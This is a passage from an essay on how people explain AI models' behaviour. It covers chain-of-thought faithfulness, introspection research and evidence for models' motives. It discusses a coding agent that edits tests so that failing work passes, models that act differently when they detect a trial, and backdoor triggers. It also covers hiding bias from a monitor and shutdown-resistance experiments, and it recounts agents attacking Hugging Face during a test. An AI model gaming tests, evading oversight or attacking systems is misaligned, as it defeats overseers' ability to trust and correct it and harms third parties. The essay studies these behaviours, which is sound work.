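Researchers can also predict how a model will do without ascribing goals or beliefs to it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and had a language model rate each question on 18 scales, which measure demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and "mind modelling". A puzzle like the one about Maxi's chocolates might get a 4 for mind modelling and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A further rating, for how hard the answer was to guess, brought the total to 19 per question. For each of 15 models, a statistical program then learned which combinations of ratings tended to go with failure.

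Zhou and colleagues report how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would again give 0.5. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unseen tasks, and 0.75 for whole unseen benchmarks (published collections of tasks). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version later published in *Nature*, gives an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This is probably the program's 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which measures how often it ranked such pairs of questions correctly, not the percentage of results it predicted correctly.

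The scales are named after concepts from human psychology, so this method still uses some mental terms. Zhou and colleagues also tried two predictors that used none and learned directly from the wording of the questions. The better one matched the scales on familiar tasks, scoring 0.84, but fell to 0.79 on new ones. The other fell to 0.74, and both did much worse on new benchmarks. Statistics alone seem to be enough while the questions stay similar, but understanding what a question demands seems to help when they change. This is roughly what Heal would expect, although here a language model supplied the understanding.

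However, the method predicts only whether a model will succeed. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of Zhou's co-authors, describes extending it to propensities, or what models tend to do, as future work. The programmer might have predicted from the ratings that the agent would fail to fix the leap-year problem, but not that it would change the tests when it failed.

We can't tell from these scores which method is best. People's expectations of GPT-4 scored 0.569 and the 18 scales scored 0.84, but the first number is an average probability and the second measures how well a predictor ranks questions. The studies also covered different models and different questions.

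### When a model seems irrational

Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models Everitt and colleagues tested, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then started building anyway. We could keep looking for a reason or conclude that there wasn't one.

Browning and Theunissen (2026) point out in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* that social scientists face the same choice when they study unfamiliar cultures. Collingwood's travellers would seem irrational to a historian who didn't know they believed in devils. A historian can miss beliefs like these by giving up looking for reasons too soon, or start inventing them by never giving up. Browning and Theunissen argue that social scientists have developed pragmatic approaches, which allow for more than one kind of explanation, and that these can help us recognise when a model's behaviour really is irrational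 and we should explain it some other way.

One pragmatic rule is to keep a proposed reason only as long as it predicts something that a simpler explanation doesn't. For example, if models take few measurements because they see no point in being precise, telling them that the result matters should make them more careful. Everitt and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash. It did better when they told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability. So a lack of motivation might explain part of the problem, while the rest could be a habit from training that the model has no reason for.

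Behaviour can also look more rational than it is. Some of the weaker models measured the same block repeatedly because they were stuck in a loop, in which having just written a command made them more likely to write it again. An observer could have mistaken this for patience.

This rule is easier to apply to animals, because we usually know what they want. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog might be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it might only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it carries on as before, it has probably just learned a habit.

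In both cases the dog wants to go into the garden, so we only have to work out how it thinks it can get there. Researchers can control what an animal wants, for example by feeding it late, and then vary what it can find out. The nearest equivalent for a language model is an instruction. But Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish tasks quickly, which could conflict with measuring blocks carefully. When a model does something odd, we therefore have to work out both what it wants and what it believes from the same behaviour.

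This makes it easy to re-enact a plan that never existed. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Smith and colleagues think that, given such narrow training, it more likely acquired a reflex to describe some nationalities more harshly. Yet we can still imagine it reasoning, "If I mention where they come from, the monitor will catch me, so I'll make them sound unreliable instead." A researcher could test this by telling the model that no monitor will read the summary. If it was hiding its bias, it might now mention nationality openly, whereas a reflex should produce the same critical language as before.

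### When the conditions change

We can generalise about a model's outputs without knowing what it wants, but the generalisation can fail when conditions change. Suppose the programmer runs the agent on 300 trial tasks and it never edits a test. If it had a 1% chance of editing one on each task, the probability of no edits would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but only for tasks like those in the trial.

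If the agent can detect that it is in a trial, it may behave differently in the programmer's real projects. Smith and colleagues warn that a model that understood its situation well enough could behave helpfully during testing and harmfully once people were using it. The programmer would then learn almost nothing new about her real projects from another 3,000 trial runs. This could happen even if the model weren't cunning. Researchers have trained models to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and nobody could discover this from conversations without the phrase.

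Generalisations also fail in more ordinary ways. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that a model's performance varies widely even between prediction tasks that use the same dataset. If a model predicts some facts about a group of people well, researchers can't assume it will predict another fact about them well.

Imagining herself in the agent's situation might help the programmer. If she pictures wanting her work accepted and knowing that someone is checking it closely, she will see why an agent might leave the tests alone during a trial. She could then remove anything that makes the trial look like one, such as a folder called "evaluation", and see whether the agent starts editing the tests. Ascribing a goal to the agent could lead her to the same experiment, but only if she ascribes the right one. If she assumes it wants only to pass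 the tests, she will expect it to edit them whether or not anyone is watching.

### How to compare the methods directly

No published study seems to test all three methods on the same behaviour. Smolin and Wilder didn't ask people to predict the models' answers, and neither did Zhou and colleagues. Vafa and colleagues studied people's expectations but didn't compare them with a statistical forecast of the same answers.

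Such a study could use a coding agent and a few hundred tasks with faulty tests. In each task, the agent might repair the program, edit the tests, write code that recognises the tests, or report the problem. Researchers would randomly divide programmers into two groups. One group would read everything the agent had received and work through the task in its place. The other would get a list of goals the agent might have and work out which action would best serve each goal. A statistical program would learn from the text and results of earlier runs, without any psychological labels. The programmers could see those runs too.

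Everyone would give a probability for each of the four actions. The researchers could score a forecast by subtracting each probability from the outcome (1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the rest), squaring the differences and adding them up. A forecast of 70% for editing the tests and 10% for each of the other actions would score 0.12 if the agent edited them and 1.32 if it reported the problem. Giving 25% to every action would always score 0.75, so a method with a higher average would predict worse than treating all four actions as equally likely.

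The most informative tasks would be those where the researchers had changed the conditions in ways not found in the earlier runs, for instance by locking the test file, making the instructions stricter or adding signs that the session was a trial. If Heal is right, people who think about the task itself should lose less accuracy on these tasks than a program that has learned only from past results. If these people do worse than the program even here, it would be hard to keep treating re-enactment as evidence about models.

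The two groups of programmers might reason in much the same way, because working out what would serve a goal also involves thinking about what to do. To tell them apart, the researchers could ask the first group to name the consideration that the agent acted on, and then run the agent again without it. Suppose a programmer correctly predicts an edit because she thinks the agent believed the expected dates were wrong. If the agent still makes the edit after learning that the dates are correct, she probably predicted the right action for the wrong reason. This would be a failure for re-enactment, even though a correct prediction is enough for someone who only wants forecasts.

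Some of the programmers will have used coding agents before, and may rely on memories of what agents did instead of thinking the task through. Each group would therefore need both experienced and inexperienced people. Otherwise a good result for re-enactment might only reflect what people had learned by watching agents from outside.

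## Whether a model acts on the reasons it states

A programmer who wants to know which consideration the coding agent acted on will usually start with what it wrote. Suppose its chain of thought contains the sentence "The expected dates look wrong, so I'll correct them." She can easily see why someone who believed this would change the dates. But if something else produced the edit, she has understood the sentence without learning why the agent made the change. Re-enacting a model's reasons from its own words can therefore work only to the extent that those words accurately report what led it to act.

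Someone trying to understand a model's reasoning often can't read the model's original words. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. When OpenAI released the reasoning behind a mathematical proof in 2026, it published a summary that two experts had rewritten using another model. Anyone who rethinks the reasoning in such a summary is working from an edited account of what the model wrote.

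### Planting a hint

Nobody has a complete record of what produced a model's answer, so researchers can't check the chain of thought against one. They can instead add something to the question that changes the answer and see whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer always came first. The models followed this pattern in their own answers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. The models' stated reasoning didn't mention influences of this kind.

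Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the version of the test that researchers now use:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Count the hint as an influence only if the model's answer changes to B.
4. Whenever that happens, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

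The result is

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers.

If a hint changes 100 answers out of 500 and the model acknowledges the hint in 25 of those 100 cases, the rate is 25%, because only changed answers count. The hint points to a wrong answer because a model that switched to the right one might just have reasoned better the second time. *CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version that counts only questions the model gets right without the hint. It also leaves out the list of options, so the model is unlikely to arrive at the hinted answer by chance.

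### How often models mention the hint

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Chen and colleagues also studied models that were rewarded in training for exploiting a hint. These models exploited hints more often, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This result is the most worrying for the programmer, because editing a test is a similar shortcut.

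Young gave similar hints to 12 models whose developers publish the weights. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained very little of the difference. Newer models acknowledged hints more often than older ones from the same developer. For example, the rate was 56.3% for Alibaba's QwQ-32B and 68.3% for its later Qwen3.5-27B.

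DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young thinks this is probably because the new hints were more explicit, the judge's standard was broader, and DeepSeek may have updated the model. So the higher rates in 2026 don't show that models have become more faithful.

The rates also depend on how acknowledgements are identified. In one of Young's two methods, a Claude model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a program searched for phrases that suggest acknowledgement and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

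| The hint | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

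The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. A model might write that the professor favours B and that it will work the problem out for itself, then give an argument for B that never mentions the professor again. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement. But if the professor's opinion determined the answer, the argument is only a stated reason, and the model has mentioned its operative reason without presenting it as a reason.

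The test can also make models look less faithful than they are. The hint about an earlier conversation changed 650 of 5,976 answers, or about 11%. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, but 186 answers, about 3%, still changed to it. If answers drift at roughly this rate whenever the prompt changes, more than a quarter of the 650 changes might have had nothing to do with the earlier conversation, and the models would have had no influence to acknowledge. A model might also mention hints it didn't use, so altering its activations to make it mention hints more often doesn't necessarily make it more faithful, as *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out.

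A programmer who reads only the agent's closing report will miss a lot that the chain of thought would have told her. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which covers 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer, 55.4% of the responses mentioned the hint in the chain of thought but not in the final answer, and only 11.8% left it out of both. Young describes a similar gap as suppression, but people who answer a multiple-choice question don't normally explain how they arrived at the answer either.

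### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

A model's stated reasoning is faithful only if it mentions what influenced the answer and the written steps help to produce that answer. Lanham and colleagues tested the second condition in Claude models by cutting the chain of thought short or inserting mistakes into it. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model was relying on the text. Young reports that this reliance varied a great deal from task to task.

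Quanta Magazine describes several results that suggest the text of a model's reasoning often matters less than it seems to. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning, and the model did no worse on a formal task. He thinks the words work like mumbling to jog one's memory, and that their meaning may be incidental. In another study, 30% to 60% of the steps in models' mathematical reasoning had very little effect on the answer.

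This last figure is compatible with a model relying on its stated reasoning. A student who checks a sum twice writes lines she could delete without changing the answer, but she still relies on the rest. The dots are stronger evidence against such reliance, because they show that a model can benefit from extra tokens even when they contain nothing to re-enact, though they don't show how often this happens. Researchers told Quanta Magazine that negative results about smaller, open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

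### Carrying the one

A model can use reasoning it writes before its answer, but an explanation it gives afterwards can't have contributed to that answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. If the estimate is in the low nineties, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, which is correct.

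The model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the traced computation. When asked, it described the method children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, so carry the one, and then 3, 5 and 1 make 9.

It's not surprising that a model's explanation of how it adds differs from how it actually adds. It can learn to explain carrying the one from the many explanations people have written. But nobody programs a model to add in any particular way, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models learn their own strategies during training. The school method may not suit them, because it works from right to left and models write from left to right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes some of the trouble models have with sums to this mismatch. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three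 mid-sized models add by manipulating numbers arranged along a helix, which is even less like the school method.

This is a problem for re-enactment. Anyone can follow the model's explanation, see that each step supports the next, and arrive at 95. The explanation correctly justifies the answer, but it misdescribes how the model reached it.

The model's reason for answering "95" was arguably that 36 and 59 make 95, and whether it carried the one is a question about mechanism. This distinction seems fair for arithmetic, since both methods are ways of finding the same sum. It doesn't help with the coding agent, because "the expected dates are wrong" and "the tests have to pass" are different reasons, and the programmer has to know which one the agent acted on.

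### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

People usually know whether they are hungry without observing their own behavior. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that isn't available to anyone else. If models had privileged access to the reasons they act on, the programmer could give the agent's account more weight than her own guess.

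Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked, for example, what the second letter of a model's answer would be if asked to continue a list of animals. They trained both Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on facts about Llama's answers to such questions. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o.

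Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might do this by self-simulation, internally working out its answer and then reading off the second letter. This is Goldman's method for predicting other people, but without the doubt about whether the two minds are similar enough. Self-simulation would only show a model what it would do, though, not why. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in a task much closer to the hint test, which was to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

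A model might also succeed at predicting itself because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training began. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared its answer with the probabilities that it and the other models gave to the sentences. A model with privileged access should describe its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but none of the tests showed this. In the grammar test, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never rose above 0.25. The models weren't trained to predict themselves, so the study doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, but it shows that Binder and colleagues needed to compare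 each model with a more similar one.

How much this matters depends on what counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. Their example is a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and inferred from it whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software selects tokens, was high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that a patient who reads a thermometer isn't introspecting about his fever, because anyone else could read it too. When Song and colleagues asked four models for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always said their temperature was high, whatever the actual setting. The models were no better at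 judging their own temperature than another model's.

The coding agent may be in the patient's position. If the programmer later asks why it changed the dates, the agent can read the session record and infer a plausible reason, but she could do that herself.

### Thoughts that an experimenter put there

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for self-reports that depend on a model's internal states and not on its earlier words. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as dust or poetry, and added it to the model's activations while asking whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Training can improve these results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026)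 cites work in which models learned to detect up to 95.5% of injections and to name 71.2% of concepts that weren't in their training.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to reasons. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, "bread", as its reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally answered that it was an accident. But if he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the reply, the model tended to answer that it had meant the word. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. So the model's answer depended on something like a record of what it had been about to say.

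However, the model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The real cause was Lindsey's injection, which the model had no information about. A model's answer to "Did you mean to do that?" may therefore deserve more trust than its answer to "Why did you do it?" *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes from the research as a whole that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but isn't reliable.

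### People make up reasons too

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave reasons that left out what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this position name whatever cause seems plausible, without looking inward, and that this is why observers who only hear about the situation tend to give the same explanations. Song and colleagues made the same comparison between models. Both comparisons test whether the subject knows anything that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

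If invented explanations don't show that people lack reasons, they don't show that models lack them either. This removes an objection to saying that the coding agent has reasons, but it isn't evidence that the agent has them. We have other evidence that people act on the reasons they state. A woman who says she is taking an umbrella because of the forecast will usually leave it at home if the forecast changes. The agent's behavior would also have to fit its explanation when circumstances change.

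The experiments show that a sincere explanation can be wrong, which somewhat weakens the case for trusting people's stated reasons. But participants chose between almost identical things, so they had little basis for preferring one. The results don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons for larger decisions, such as moving house.

A child learns to carry the one and to describe doing so in the same lessons, so the description is usually right. But a model can learn that description from human writing while training gives it a different method, so its description is less likely to match how it adds.

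Sandis's defence of the shoppers may also apply to the hint test. Just as a stocking's position may have made it seem smoother, the professor's opinion might make an argument for B look convincing, and the model might then choose B because of the argument. Researchers could test this by inserting an obvious mistake into the argument and leaving the hint alone. If the model still chooses B however bad the argument gets, the argument wasn't its reason.

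### Weber's two requirements

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) thought that an explanation of what someone did has to meet two requirements. It must make sense, meaning that we can see how the person's motive would lead to the action. Otherwise even a perfect regularity is just an unintelligible statistic. The explanation must also be causally correct, meaning that experience gives us grounds to think such a motive really does lead to such an action. Even the most intelligible account is only a plausible hypothesis until we have that evidence. These requirements include what Collingwood wanted from an explanation and much of what Hempel later demanded.

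Weber used arithmetic to illustrate the difference between the requirement of meaning and the causal requirement. A correct calculation makes sense to us because it follows our rules for calculating, but we can learn only from experience how often people calculate correctly. Claude's explanation that it added by carrying the one meets the requirement of meaning but not the causal requirement. A tendency to edit test files after repeated failures would meet only the causal one.

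To apply both requirements to the coding agent, the programmer would begin with its stated reason, that the expected dates are wrong. She would think it through, using only the files and messages the agent had, and ask whether it favours changing the dates over the alternatives, such as reporting the problem. If it does, she would run the task many times with that consideration removed and many times with some unstated influence removed instead. The effect of each is

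P(edit | influence present) − P(edit | influence removed).

Suppose the agent edits the dates in 120 of 200 ordinary runs. It edits them in 112 of 200 when the test file cites an official calendar confirming them, but in only 20 of 200 when the dates are still unconfirmed and the programmer says she will accept the work with failing tests. Removing the stated reason lowers the rate by 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with this many runs, while removing the pressure to pass lowers it by 50. She should conclude that the stated reason makes sense but usually isn't why the agent edits the dates, and then think through the pressure to pass in the same way.

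If the stated reason did make a large difference, she would still need to rule out a coincidence like the one in Davidson's climber example, where a belief and desire cause the climber to let go but aren't his reason for doing so. The word "wrong" in the agent's reasoning might trigger the edit no matter what it referred to. To test for this, she could vary how good the reason is across runs, so that a calendar program contradicts the expected dates, a colleague vaguely remembers a problem with them, or a comment says that the font is wrong. An agent that acts on the stated reason should edit the dates most often when the calendar program contradicts them and should ignore the comment about the font. The programmer has to understand why one piece of evidence is better than another to predict this order, so the causal test depends on the kind of thinking used in re-enactment.

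Results like these would show what usually causes the agent's behavior in such situations, but the programmer originally asked about one edit. To answer that question, she could replay the saved session from just before the edit, suppress whatever in the model represents the dates as wrong, and see whether the agent still changes them.

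## What each answer would license

The programmer might use her view about why the coding agent changed the dates to predict what the agent will do next, argue with it, decide whom to blame, or ask whether she owes it anything. Evidence good enough for one of these purposes can be far too weak for another.

### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to understand the program that scored the test, and less to steal answers.

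Much of the evidence for this motive comes from what the agents wrote. Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag the reasons they gave. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. At least 86 agents therefore had both tags, so the totals don't show which motive mattered more. The model also chose a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer in about 60 cases and solutions or records in about 30. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the tags in detail.

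A different model might have tagged the agents differently. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026, *Position*) scored the same set of model answers several times, changing only the judging model and the rules for turning its scores into a verdict. The share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

The agents' situation makes the motive more convincing. Many were confident that nobody could solve their task in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. Someone in that position has little use for more answers and a strong interest in how the scorer works. In fact OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. An observer who knew this, and didn't think the problem through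 from the agents' side, would find the attack baffling. The agents' false belief makes sense of it, just as, in Collingwood's example, a man's belief in devils makes sense of his going the long way round the mountains.

But the agents may have joined simply because the others had, and repeated a reason they had read in the others' messages. Over 90% of those active on their shared message board took part, often without much deliberation. One agent's behavior is slight evidence against this explanation. It had directed much of the cheating, but seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the others found no connection between the company and the programs used in the test.

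A better test would be to replay the agents' sessions from just before they joined, adding a note from OpenAI saying that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, most of them should submit their answers and leave Hugging Face alone. If they were following the other agents, the note should make little difference. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test because they had no access to the model behind most of the agents.

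Gupta and colleagues would class the claim about the agents' motive as causal. They distinguish causal claims from behavioural claims about how often a model does something and functional claims about what effects its behaviour has. They think a claim about intent needs causal evidence, which researchers get by changing the suspected cause and ruling out other explanations. By this standard the motive is still a hypothesis, and Wijk and colleagues were right to write "seemed". The suspected cause can be a condition in the prompt, though, so the replay with a note would count as causal evidence even if nobody examined the network. That would satisfy an interpretationist, but a representationalist would also want to find the state that represents the scorer and show that it drove the agents to join.

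Someone who doubts that the agents had any motive can still explain much of the cheating. An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and agents given impossible tasks search widely for ways to cheat. A developer could therefore remove those tasks without settling whether the agents had a motive. She could also tell the agents how scoring works, in case the scorer was the motive, and keep solutions out of their reach, in case it wasn't.

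She needs the motive when she has to predict what agents will do in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a human reviewer marks the next test. If the agents wanted to get past whatever judged their work, she should expect them to try to find out how the reviewer decides. A record of how agents behave in automatically scored tests has no obvious implication for this case.

### What the chimpanzees did

Researchers have over-read impressive behaviour before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". She seemed to have coined a phrase for something new. But her trainers had raised her like a child, and they recorded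 her most impressive signing without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences. When he reviewed video recordings of every exchange, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly requesting an orange. A simpler explanation was that Nim kept signing until he got what he wanted.

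Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. People who repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In other experiments, researchers tell a model both to pursue a goal at all costs and to shut down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers there too, the shutdown experiment may only show what models do when their instructions conflict. Gupta and colleagues report that researchers later traced much of the apparent self-preservation in one such experiment to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

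*Lessons from a Chimp* appeared a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and some of its criticisms don't apply there. Nobody told the agents to attack a company. Their instructions allowed only one way of completing the task, about 700 agents took part, and the company was real, so it is much harder to dismiss what they did as an anecdote or as obedience to a contrived story. The criticisms still apply to the explanation of why the agents did it. Wijk and colleagues relied on a language model to pick out revealing passages, which they found often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They worry that this made their picture of the agents too charitable. Washoe's trainers had the same problem, and anyone who practises re-enactment without checking the result risks it too.

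*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that some of this research has produced anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses, but maintains that the behaviour it has uncovered is worrying. This seems right, because how much an anecdote can prove depends on the claim. A single well-documented case refutes the claim that a model never deceives its users, but it can't establish how often the model does. Summerfield and colleagues draw an analogy with a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. We would have to watch more of her calls to tell whether she cheats.

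Summerfield and colleagues also object to saying that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming", because a model may only be playing a role. Defenders of such language can reply that most users only ever deal with a model's usual persona, so it is useful to know what that persona believes and wants, even if it is only a role. This justifies using the persona's motives to predict what the persona will do, but not what the model will do in conditions where it might drop the persona, which are often the ones safety researchers care about most.

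Waiting for causal evidence could mean acting too late. Gupta and colleagues answer that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, and that precaution should affect what people do about uncertain evidence, not how they describe it. Suppose a developer thinks there is only a 5% chance that its agents will attack another company during the next test, and that an attack would cost £10 million. The expected loss is £500,000, so the developer should be willing to spend £100,000 on precautions that would prevent the attack, and it can do so without claiming to know what the agents want.

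### Taking a model's word

People rely on thermometers without attributing reasons to them, and they can rely on a model's answers in the same way if the model has a good enough record. The philosopher Richard Moran argued in 2005 that believing a person is different. On his view, someone who tells me that a bridge is safe gives me her assurance as well as evidence, and takes responsibility for what she has told me. When the coding agent reports that all tests pass, it isn't clear that anything has taken responsibility for the report. The programmer can still use the report as evidence, but it is poor evidence that the program works, because the agent changed the dates to get the tests to pass.

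Wijk and colleagues had to decide how far to trust a model's analysis. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found mistakes in the analysis, and although they noticed no lies, they couldn't rule them out.

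If the investigators check 50 of the analyst's tags at random and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the tags are wrong, since 0.94⁵⁰ is about 0.05. This is true even of a dishonest analyst, provided it can't tell which tags they will check. But a dishonest analyst would save its few false tags for the agents that matter most, while a careless one's mistakes could be anywhere. So besides a source's average reliability, we need to know whether it has any reason to mislead us, or at least whether its mistakes tend to favour one side.

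A sceptic can agree that the mistakes might favour one side, and explain this by training. But she can't detect it from an ordinary error rate, and she may not think to look for a pattern of omissions that help that side unless she imagines what an analyst with something to hide would leave out. Re-enactment is therefore useful to her even if she believes the system has no thoughts of its own.

### Arguing with a model

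When we argue with someone, we offer a consideration and expect her to change her mind because it supports a different conclusion. This seems to require that she be more than a reliable source. During the attack, one agent thought of emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the other agents whether they agreed. Another agent refused on the grounds that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security. The first agent dropped the plan and recorded the refusal and the reason for it.

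It is tempting to say that one agent persuaded the other. But the agent had asked for consent or a veto, and it might have obeyed any veto. A researcher could find out by replaying the exchange with a veto that gives no reason, and again with a veto that gives a silly one. The same comparison works for a person arguing with a model. She could measure how far it responds to the quality of an argument by

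P(changes its answer | good argument) − P(changes its answer | bad argument),

making both arguments equally long and equally insistent. If a good argument changes the model's answer 70% of the time and a bad one 65% of the time, she has mostly been applying pressure. If the figures are 70% and 10%, it makes sense to say that she is arguing with it, and she can improve her chances by thinking harder about the subject.

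The re-enactment view best fits the practice of arguing with a model, because someone who argues has to see for herself how a consideration bears on the question. An interpretationist can say that a large difference between the two figures is enough to make a model responsive to reasons. A representationalist would ask whether the argument changed what the model believes or only what it accepts for the sake of the conversation, which matters if she wants the model to act on the conclusion later. The sceptic would describe the exchange as a search for effective prompts. She might type the same sentences, but she would have no special reason to prefer sound arguments to unsound ones that worked equally well.

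Less is needed when the argument comes from the model. If a model gives the programmer a proof that her leap-year rule is wrong, she can check every step and accept the conclusion on her own judgement, without trusting the model or supposing that it understood the proof. She is less protected when the argument depends on facts she can't check, because then she is taking the model's word again.

### Resentment and management

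In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes we can take towards people. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only contempt would make me resent him. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the good or ill will people show us, and when we feel them, we treat each other as participants in a relationship. We can instead take what Strawson called the objective attitude and treat a person as someone to manage, cure or train.

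Strawson distinguished two ways to defend someone against resentment. "He didn't know" removes the resentment but still treats the man as a participant, someone we would resent if he had known. "He's only a small child" takes him at least partly out of the group of people it makes sense to resent. The programmer could defend the coding agent in either way. She treats it as something that could have wronged her if she says that it didn't know the dates were correct, but not if she says that it's only a language model.

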